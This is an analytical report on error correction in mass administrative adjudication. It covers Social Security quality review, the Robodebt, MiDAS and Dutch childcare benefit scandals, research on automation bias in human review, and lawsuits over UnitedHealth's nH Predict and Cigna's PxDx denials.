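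They report large gains in both speed and quality. The Council handled 126,992 requests for review in 2011 and 176,251 in 2013 with slightly fewer staff, a rise from about 100 to 146 per employee. But it is hard to tell how much the feedback improved judges' decisions, because the Council introduced new software, training and feedback over the same few years and didn't choose at random which judges got help. Judges picked out for an unusual number of errors would probably have shown fewer the next year even without help. Ray also designed much of the system he was assessing.

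The agency may not have fully sustained the effort. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* says GAO found that the agency had put less emphasis on its quality reviews and that the reviews might be flawed.

### Software that checks every draft

Insight, the Social Security software that scans decisions and flags possible problems, could in principle overcome the limits of small samples, because it can check every decision it can process. By 2022 the agency had a tool that could flag more than 30 types of error before a decision went out, according to The Regulatory Review.

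*The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), a report by the agency's inspector general, collects the best available figures. In one internal study, the office that supports the Appeals Council compared analysts' work with and without Insight on about 50,000 cases over five months.

| | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the analyst recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
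| Cases returned to the analyst for more work | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Analysts who used Insight also finished a case 4.7 days sooner on average. These differences are encouraging, but using the program was voluntary, so more careful analysts may have been more likely to try it, or analysts may have used it on easier cases. Recording more errors is also an improvement only if the errors are real.

A second study of two of the program's flags found that more than 86 percent of the warnings from each were correct. This figure doesn't measure how many errors the program misses. One employee told SSA OIG about legal errors in a decision that Insight hadn't flagged. Of the 274 users who answered a survey, 219 thought the flags were accurate.

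Insight mainly checks whether a decision is internally consistent and follows agency policy. It doesn't search the claimant's file, so it could pass a decision that ignores the most important medical scan.

The evidence is weakest for the agency's main goal. Social Security gave Insight to decision writers in all its hearing offices by September 2018, expecting better drafts and fewer remands from the Appeals Council. The agency's inspector general couldn't tell whether either had happened because the agency hadn't collected the necessary data. The agency agreed to develop better measures but said that using Insight couldn't guarantee fewer remands.

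Insight was still in the agency's AI inventory in 2024, and ACT-IAC's *Insight*, an undated description from a government technology group, describes staff using it for both hearings and appeals. It is unclear whether it has reduced remands by 2026. The Board of Veterans' Appeals has consulted Social Security about heat maps. Overall, the best experiment tested a programme that failed, and the evidence for the more promising methods is weak.

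### The Administrative Conference's advice

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a small federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure. It issued the 1973 recommendation and returned to the subject in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021). Daniel Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray wrote the report behind the new recommendation. Ho and Marcus had studied the Board, and Ray had built much of Social Security's system.

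The recommendation compares four ways to choose cases for review:

| Method | Useful for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review every case | Agencies with few cases | Impractical at high volume |
| Random sample | Agencies with many cases | Reviewers spend time on cases with no problems |
| Random sample with extra cases of chosen types | Known areas of difficulty | Can systematically miss some problems |
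| Targeted selection | Studying a known problem | Can miss other problems |

ACUS suggests that agencies combine methods of judging quality and warns them not to rely on appeals alone. Reviewers should consider both how a decision would fare on appeal and whether its reasoning is sound. Judges should get individual feedback, and the people who write the rules should hear about recurring problems. AI can help reviewers find possible errors but shouldn't replace their judgment.

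This advice is sensible and addresses most of what went wrong at the Board, but it is not binding, and much of it is only to "consider" a step. Under it, reviewers should be free from pressure by the people whose work they check, but at the Board the pressure came from the need to report a good number to Congress. The suggestions most relevant to that problem are that agencies publish their review standards and consider releasing anonymised case data, so that outsiders can test their claims.

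### Hearings, management, or both?

Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a 2020 law review article, that agencies have held court-like hearings for decades and still struggle to reach an adequate level of accuracy. According to them, *Goldberg v. Kelly* rested on the premise that the way to get accurate decisions is to give people the procedural rights they would have in court.

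Legal scholars are still developing Mashaw's view that accuracy depends on management. In *The New Due Process*, a forthcoming article, Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer (2027) argue that due process should cover how courts are designed and run, as well as the rights of litigants who are able to use them. Management can reach errors that nobody appeals, but there is a risk in letting an agency assess its own work. Ames and colleagues conclude that the Board used quality review to reassure Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

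They propose combining outside intervention, oversight by people with a stake in the system, and internal management, based partly on a pilot that Ames designed while he ran the Board's review office. For example, Congress could require an error rate based on a published standard, veterans' groups could examine the data, and managers could use the results to retrain judges and clarify rules. Outsiders would make it harder for the Board to choose a flattering measure, and managers would do the detailed work that a court can't.

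The hybrid view fits the Board's failure better than either of the other views, but it needs its own test. The best test would be to randomly select judges, rather than drafts, for detailed feedback and compare their later decisions with those of judges who received none.

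## Why did appeals fail to stop large automated errors?

An agency that learns little from appeals can repeat one mistake for years. In the 2010s, welfare agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands did this, wrongly demanding money from many thousands of people. The programmes continued even though people could appeal in all three places, and those who did in Australia and Michigan often won.

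### Robodebt

Australia calculates many benefits fortnightly, so a person's earnings in one fortnight affect only that fortnight's payment. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the government benefits office. Between July 2015 and November 2019, software compared those reports with tax records, which gave only a total for a longer period. The software divided that total evenly and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly income, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains. This "income averaging" involved no machine learning.

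An example with invented figures shows the fault. A benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A casual shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. In the other half she gets no shifts, correctly reports no earnings, and receives the full A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights. Her employer keeps her on the books all year, so her tax record gives a single figure for the year, A$26,000.

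1. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 a fortnight.
2. On earnings of A$1,000, the benefit would be 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or A$50.
3. She received A$500, so the software finds an overpayment of A$450 for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of A$5,850.
5. A 10 percent "recovery fee" brings it to A$6,435.

She owes nothing. Averaging works for someone who earns a steady wage all year, but few such people need unemployment benefits.

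Before Robodebt, officials used the same data matching only to find cases to investigate. Kyrou, the judge who then headed the federal appeals tribunal, said in a 2024 speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, that officials reviewed the most suspicious files by hand and often contacted the employer. Without that manual step, cases rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week, Daly notes in *Artificial Administration in Action*. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

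People could appeal a debt to the tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, its first tier questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, so claimants who raised the issue had a good chance. But the first tier ruled on averaging only about once for every 800 people with an unlawful debt.

One of those rulings came in March 2017 from Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. He asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It didn't attend, and its written submissions didn't answer two of the questions. He ruled that averaging was unlawful. The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, but it kept averaging and didn't mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases.

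The scheme ended because of a test case in the Federal Court brought by Deanna Amato, who had learned of her debt only when the government took her tax refund. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid, eight days after the law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action for other people affected by the scheme.

In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected through averaging and cancel the rest. It added A$112 million in a class action settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a further A$475 million in compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Most people who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without further proof, or ask for an individual assessment that may pay more. Some people bereaved by a death that a Robodebt helped cause can also claim. According to Services Australia's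 *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the fixed payments should arrive by March 2027, but individually assessed payments won't start until mid-2028.

The government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme has instead cost more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

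### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find fraud in October 2013. MiDAS also used fixed rules rather than machine learning. If records suggested a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer, the agency's "logic trees" required a finding of fraud, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit over the system. Some cases involved a mistake much like Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that people hadn't earned those wages in the weeks they claimed benefits.

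The agency eventually reopened every fraud case from the period that nobody had appealed, so Michigan provides unusually good evidence about unappealed decisions. The results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The last row is derived from the first two.

| Who made the fraud finding | Unappealed cases | Share reversed on review |
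|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases, about 7 percent of the total. Claimants apparently did very well in those appeals. The state auditor found that only 8 percent of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Michigan claimants who didn't appeal had nearly as strong a case as those who did, at least when the computer had decided alone. In the 2019 Medicare Advantage sample, by contrast, unappealed denials were wrong far less often than the reversal rate would suggest.

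These are error rates for accusations of fraud. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher figure, 93 percent, from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, nearly two years after the practice began. By then it faced a federal lawsuit and critical reports by local journalists. It is hard to say which mattered more, but there is little sign that the lost appeals led to the change.

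The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The Michigan Court of Claims did not give final approval to a separate $20 million compensation settlement until January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks their entitlement later. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share of the childcare bill lost the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parent could prove she had paid €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. The authority would have reclaimed the full €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have reclaimed roughly €400.

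A self-learning model scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. For part of that time, the scores also depended on whether the applicant was Dutch, which the country's data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. But officials also targeted whole groups of families through ordinary fraud investigations of the families' childcare agencies. And once officials opened a file, the all-or-nothing rule did the same damage however they had selected it. It is therefore unclear how much of the harm the model caused.

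Parents could file an objection with the tax authority, then appeal to a district court and finally to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases. Until October 2019 the Council of State upheld the strict rule, which meant that many parents lost despite having good reasons to complain.

Other warnings had no more effect at first. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, told managers in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. The managers didn't do so, and the memo didn't become public until 2020. In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in the same group and recommended compensation. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry reported that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government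 resigned a month later.

Parents the state accepts as victims receive at least €30,000. By 2025 it had accepted about 40,000 of the nearly 70,000 who applied, and many were still waiting for decisions on their further losses. These figures can't show an error rate, because they cover only parents who came forward. In December 2024, Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

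### Where the challenges broke down

Four explanations are common in accounts of these failures, but not all of them fit every case.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People had to disprove the agency's claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notices failed to inform people | Often | Often | In part |
| Rulings against the agency bound nobody else | Yes | Probably | No, the top court backed the agency |
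| The agency took money before any review | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**The burden of proof fell on the person.** Normally a person can win by pointing out that the agency has no evidence, but under Robodebt missing evidence counted against them. They had to produce payslips or bank statements, sometimes from many years earlier, or the software would use their averaged income. According to Daly, many people accepted the averaged figure, perhaps because they assumed it was right. In Michigan, failing to respond was enough for a finding of fraud, which ordinarily requires proof of intent. Dutch parents had to document every payment. In all three cases, the result could depend more on how well someone kept records than on whether they owed anything.

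**Notice.** Some Australians faced the recovery fee although the first letter may never have reached them. In Michigan, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later found that the forms didn't make clear that the agency was accusing people of fraud. The agency also sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Bad notice probably largely explains why so few people appealed in Michigan. It explains less in the Netherlands, where parents generally knew that they had lost the benefit, though letters often didn't specify which document was missing.

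**First-tier rulings set no precedent.** In Australia, first-tier hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish its decisions. Claimants who won had no reason to appeal further. The department could have appealed to the second tier, which usually publishes its decisions, but it never did so over income averaging. In May 2018, internal advice was against one such appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department then justified its continued use of averaging by saying that not every tribunal member rejected the method.

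This is a variation on the selection of disputes that Priest and Klein described. The claimant had one debt at stake and the department had the whole scheme, so the department had reason to concede single cases to avoid a ruling that would apply to all of them.

Some officials also didn't know what the tribunal had decided. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch hadn't read a key ruling, and told the later public inquiry that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. The excuse is weak, because that is about 33 decisions per person per year, and staff didn't need to read every decision to notice the same legal objection dozens of times.

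The Dutch case shows why publishing rulings and following them isn't enough to correct errors. The Council of State's judgments were public and lower courts generally followed them, which helped keep the error going as long as the Council upheld the all-or-nothing rule.

**Agencies took or withheld money before settling disputes.** Australia deducted supposed debts from benefits and took tax refunds. Michigan seized tax refunds and wages. The Dutch authority stopped payments while it investigated, leaving parents with childcare bills to pay. People who have just lost money find it harder to pay for advice, and an agency that already has the money has less reason to hurry. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that Australia's benefits agency generally stop collecting while someone disputes a debt.

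Michigan seems not to have learned this from MiDAS. During the pandemic, the same agency allegedly ordered people to repay benefits before it had dealt with their protests or appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement*, 2024). A judge gave final approval to a $55 million settlement of the lawsuit over these claims in May 2025 (Ferguson, *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal*, 2025).

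Only the burden of proof and early collection clearly apply to all three cases. This is weak evidence about causes, because the cases are famous for having gone wrong. Tax offices routinely ask people for records and collect disputed sums without causing a national scandal. The combination seems most dangerous when the original claim is likely to be false.

### Citron's case for testing the software

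The law professor Citron anticipated much of this in *Technological Due Process* (2008), arguing that automation bypasses two protections in American law. An agency must give a person notice and a chance to be heard when it decides her case, and it usually has to let the public comment on a draft before it makes a rule for everyone. Software decides cases and makes rules at once, without either protection. A programmer can change a rule, often by accident, while translating it into code that then decides thousands of cases.

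Colorado's benefits system contained more than 900 rules that had never gone through public comment. It ended Medicaid for breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that no state or federal law authorised.

Citron doubted that hearings would catch large automated errors. People who get a vague notice may not ask for a hearing. If they do, the system may have kept no record of the facts and rules behind its decision, and the hearing officer may assume that the computer is right. An expert could explain what went wrong, but would probably cost too much to be required under the *Mathews v. Eldridge* test, which weighs the value of an extra safeguard against its expense.

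The problem is that the test is usually applied to one person at a time. Let *F* be the cost of investigating the software and *b* the value of correcting one decision. In a single appeal, the investigation is worth paying for only if *b* > *F*. If the same fault affects *n* people, the condition should be *nb* > *F*. The average unlawful Robodebt claim was about A$4,070. A hypothetical A$500,000 investigation would cost far more than correcting one such claim was worth, but it would pay for itself if it led to the cancellation of 123 of them, and Robodebt affected 433,000 people.

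So Citron proposed replacing part of the courtroom contest, where the claimant has to find and prove the fault, with "inquisitorial" quality control. Officials would have a duty to look for faults themselves by testing the system before and during use. A tester could easily have found the Robodebt fault by entering the records of someone who worked half the year and seeing a false debt appear. Daly reports that Centrelink did no modelling before the launch to find out how many debts would be too high.

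The three scandals support Citron's claims about notice and the value of testing, but give less support to the claim about trust in computers. People who got a hearing often won. Australian tribunal members rejected averaging far more often than they accepted it, and few Michigan appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. The Dutch courts deferred too much, but mainly to a harsh reading of the law rather than to a computer's output.

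Citron later came to think this approach was too narrow. In *The Automated Administrative State*, she and Ryan Calo argue that scholars, including themselves, had concentrated on restoring rights that automation took away. They argue that scholars should also ask why agencies have power at all. Legislatures delegate decisions to agencies because of their expertise and ability to adapt, and an agency gives up both when it hands its decisions to software its staff don't understand.

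Their main example is Arkansas, which replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people with an algorithm that set their hours of home care. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they didn't know how the system worked and had missed errors the claimants' side had found. An appeal to those officials could hardly have worked, since they couldn't have explained the decision or recognised what was wrong with it.

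This criticism fits Arkansas much better than Robodebt. Robodebt's averaging is simple enough to do on paper, and government lawyers had explained the legal problem before the scheme began. The government had the expertise, but the people running the scheme didn't act on it.

### Remedies for a whole group

If a fault affects thousands of people, a remedy has to reach those who never appealed. The three cases tried several.

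A test case can settle the law for everyone, and Amato's did so quickly once it was ready to be decided. But the agency can avoid a ruling by giving in to the individual. Madeleine Masterton challenged Robodebt before Amato did, and the government wiped her debt before the court could decide whether averaging was lawful. A test case therefore needs a lawyer with more than one client, or a claimant whose case the government can't easily end by giving in.

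An ombudsman can investigate a pattern of complaints without waiting for anyone to sue, but usually can only recommend changes. The Dutch ombudsman was right in 2017, and the tax authority still didn't compensate the families. An ombudsman who depends on the agency for information is also easy to mislead. Australia's ombudsman reported on Robodebt in 2017, and the Royal Commission later found that deception involving one of the responsible departments had shaped that report, according to the Federal Court of Australia's 2026 judgment.

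Class actions have more force. The Robodebt action covered about 648,000 people, and its first settlement paid many of them without requiring them to file a claim. But about 202,000 got nothing and still lost the right to sue over the same matters. The judge thought their claims were weak because the government had calculated their final debts from payslips and similar records. He also saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The much larger settlement in 2026 was based on these documents. The first settlement paid people sooner, but far less than the claims turned out to be worth.

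A settlement that requires people to come forward has the same problem as appeals. About 116,000 people had registered for the 2026 Robodebt settlement when the judge approved it. In Michigan, the agency first estimated that MiDAS had affected as many as 40,000 people, but a ruling on filing deadlines excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken before 9 March 2015. Of the 8,205 people left, only 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*.

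Mass reopening, where the agency finds and corrects the affected decisions itself, did the most for people who hadn't appealed. By the time the first Robodebt class action settled, the government had refunded A$707.9 million, more than six times the settlement. Michigan's review reversed about 44,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, nearly nine times as many cases as appeals had resolved. The Dutch government instead asked parents to apply and assessed each application individually, which is partly why compensation has taken so long.

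The weakness of mass reopening is that it depends on the agency to act. Australia began its refunds only after losing in court, and Michigan completed its review two years after it stopped the automated decisions. Designers of appeals systems need to decide what should oblige an agency to reopen cases sooner.

### Would better appeals have made a difference?

There is a good argument that these were failures of law and policy, and that no appeal system could have made up for them.

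In late 2014, before Robodebt started, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Ministers heard in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet weeks later left out averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. When criticism grew in 2017, the responsible minister used information about individual recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's problems. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power. Officials and ministers who disregarded legal warnings and criticism could presumably have disregarded another tribunal decision too.

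The errors did not depend on the software either. Treating an unanswered questionnaire as fraud was a policy choice, and Michigan's agency later reversed 44 percent of the unappealed findings in which an investigator had also been involved. Dutch officials could apply the all-or-nothing rule by hand. Automation mattered more for the number of people affected. The Australian department could not have pursued 20,000 people a week if it had had to check each case.

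But appeals exist partly to stop officials from acting unlawfully, so blaming the officials does little to excuse the appeals system. Australian tribunal members had identified the fault by March 2017 at the latest. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia concluded that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or appealing to a court for a final answer. If the government had promptly done either, the scheme might have ended more than two years earlier. Kyrou believes that Australia's later tribunal reforms would have forced a resolution at that point, though he accepts that the department could still have tried to settle the case to avoid a ruling.

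The policy explanation is most convincing for the Netherlands, where parents reached the highest court and lost. In Michigan, even if every appeal had succeeded, more than nine in ten fraud findings would have stood. Australia is the clearest failure of appeal design, because people proved the error to a tribunal but had no way to make its ruling apply to anyone else.

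## Can human reviewers correct AI decisions?

Michigan's review of its fraud cases gives a rough idea of how much human involvement can help. The agency reversed a much smaller share of findings when an investigator had taken part than when the computer had decided alone. The investigators probably prevented some errors, though they may also have had different kinds of cases. Even so, the agency later reversed nearly 10,000 findings in which an investigator had taken part.

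### What a reviewer has to do

To correct an AI system's decision, a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, have evidence that the system lacked or misread, and have the time and authority to overrule it. Even a careful investigator who sees only an unanswered questionnaire can't tell whether the person is cheating or never received it.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it, makes AI errors harder for reviewers to notice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A related problem is anchoring, where a person's answer shifts towards the first one she sees. A nurse who would have estimated 30 days of care might say 20 after seeing a prediction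 of 14.

Researchers can measure automation bias by asking people for an answer before showing them the machine's, then counting how often they switch from a right answer to the machine's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this method in a study of pathologists' work.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, so a reviewer can add errors as well as remove them. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of right ones that she overrides. For a yes-or-no decision, the error rate after review is

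*w*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *w*)*f*

Review reduces errors only if *wh* is greater than (1 − *w*)*f*, where *w* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong drafts the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of right drafts the reviewer mistakenly reverses. Nevada's contract for its appeals tool allowed one wrong draft in ten, so *w* could be 0.1. Suppose a referee corrects half of the wrong drafts and mistakenly reverses 5 percent of the right ones. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 50 errors and introduces 45. Her 95 reversals make her look like an active, independent reviewer, but they reduce the error rate only from 10 percent to 9.5 percent.

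### How often do people follow wrong advice?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. Many review systems also make correction take extra work, since an official can approve a recommendation with one click but has to write a justification to reject it.

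Even experts can be misled by an AI system's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when researchers showed them an AI system's wrong answer.

But many experiments may exaggerate how often professionals go along with a machine at work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where people earn more by finishing quickly. The workers did tasks they knew little about and had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts doing a task from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found no bias also tested experts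 on such tasks.

Rejecting correct advice may be a more common mistake than following incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. In both groups, participants followed incorrect advice at most 9 percent of the time and were more likely to reject correct advice. But the experiment tested only errors of commission, so it couldn't detect problems that people missed because the AI system didn't flag them.

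There is less evidence about language models in benefit offices. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of delays in US food assistance, mentions a randomised trial that gave caseworkers a chatbot based on a language model. The chatbot helped them answer factual questions when it was accurate, but a caseworker who needs its help often can't tell whether it is right. *Trusting the Tool* also cites recent research on people who use language models for office work. Fluent assistance made them feel they understood the material well, but they learned the least. A referee who reads a polished draft ruling could easily get the same false sense of understanding the case.

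### Judges who ignore the score

Some of the best field evidence comes from criminal courts, because many American judges see a risk score before they decide on bail or a sentence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, reports that judges followed the recommendations of one bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment, 70 percent of the time.

That figure is a poor measure of the tool's influence, because it counts judges as following the tool even when they would have released the defendant anyway. To measure influence, researchers have to compare judges' decisions with and without the tool. A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment did this and found that the tool had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' later behaviour, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026).

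In Virginia, higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The state didn't get the improvement in public safety that the tool's designers had expected. Judges in Kentucky also adjusted to a risk tool at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. So reviewers' behaviour in the first months may not last, and an agency that tests them only at launch could misjudge how they will behave later.

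*Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The researchers collected facts from the case reports that might explain the difference, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances. The better judges were less likely to release defendants who had aggravating circumstances or faced charges of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one did little to predict misconduct before trial.

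Both groups had information that the tool lacked, but only one group used it well. With so few judges, this result is only suggestive. It fits the formula, in which the value of extra evidence depends on whether it raises *h* more than *f*.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, used evidence of this kind to argue that policies calling for human oversight rest on the mistaken assumption that people can provide it. He examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021).

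Green first argues that people are bad at judging an algorithm's output. Its advice can make their predictions more accurate on average, but they are usually wrong to override it. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, often override recommendations to release defendants, which puts more people in jail.

Second, a policy that relies on this oversight makes a flawed tool seem safe enough to use, so an agency can adopt the tool without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame the official who approved the result. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the agency went ahead.

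The best evidence against the first step comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) used this fault to test whether workers noticed. They were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they had the caller's account and other records, so they could see when a score didn't fit the family's situation.

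The Allegheny County case is strong evidence that some people can oversee algorithms, but it doesn't show that most can. The workers there had their own information and a familiar task. In Green's examples, people often had neither, or they used their discretion to apply their own preferences, such as caution about release.

The second step of Green's argument is harder to answer. In experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, even a minimal human review made an algorithm's decision seem fair to most people, which suggests that oversight can lend a bad tool legitimacy. Green's remedy also still applies despite the reply to his first step, because if oversight works in some offices and fails in others, an agency needs to find out whether it works in its own.

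In *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, Haim (2024) reaches a similar view from the study of bureaucracy. He argues that agencies should structure how officials use an algorithm's output, because requiring a human in the process accomplishes very little by itself. But he trusts an agency's internal rules more than courts or legislatures, which is hard to accept after Robodebt.

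### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The most prominent dispute over whether humans really review AI decisions is in health insurance. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, owns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. The plaintiffs, including the estates of patients who have died, say that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgment to cut off care.

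They also allege that the company told employees to keep nursing facility stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and disciplined or fired those who didn't. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the allegation is true, an employee could have noticed an error and had good evidence for it, but had no real authority to correct it.

The plaintiffs' best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. They base this on an allegation that patients who appeal denials win more than 90 percent of the time, which they make "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but haven't yet proved it. Even if that figure is correct, it measures how often appealed denials are reversed, not how often nH Predict is wrong. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable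 Care Act plans, not Medicare Advantage. If both numbers applied to nH Predict, appeals would have overturned fewer than 2 in every 1,000 denials and provided almost no information about the rest.

UnitedHealth denies all of these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). It gives its fullest account of the process in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026):

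1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows the patient's stay. About 1,500 of them do this work.
2. The coordinator uses nH Predict to plan for the patient's discharge and to help choose dates for checking whether she still needs the care.
3. On each date, the coordinator collects records from the facility. She can approve more care but can't deny it.
4. If she can't establish that the care is necessary, she refers the case to a medical director, a doctor who applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. naviHealth has about 122 medical directors, who get 8 to 12 weeks of training.

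The company adds that coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023. If so, the tool can't have caused the high reversal rate for nursing facility requests that federal inspectors found in June 2024.

A doctor who never sees the prediction can't anchor on it directly. But even by UnitedHealth's account, the software somewhat influences when a coordinator examines a patient's need for care, and therefore which cases reach a doctor and when. An early predicted date gives the company an early chance to stop paying. The doctor's independence protects the patient only if the doctor also gets a full file and feels free to approve care. The two sides dispute whether that happened in practice.

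In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents that could help answer this question. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers the company's policies since 2017, how it developed and used nH Predict, and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions. It also covers evaluations, pay and discipline for the staff who made recommendations about care, and the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board. The company doesn't have to disclose the software's source code, data or rules. The personnel records are probably more useful for assessing human oversight, since they could show whether employees were penalized for disagreeing with the tool.

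The order cited a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after 2019. But the insurer hired naviHealth and began using nH Predict at the same time, so the increase alone doesn't show how much the software contributed.

The court hasn't decided whether the allegations are true. In 2025 it dismissed most of the claims and left a contract dispute over whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. A trial could therefore establish who made the denials without establishing how many were medically wrong. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class action status and requires the case to be ready for trial by December 2027.

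### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a process the insurer Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on the list Cigna accepts for a test or treatment. If it isn't, a Cigna doctor signs the denial. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials.

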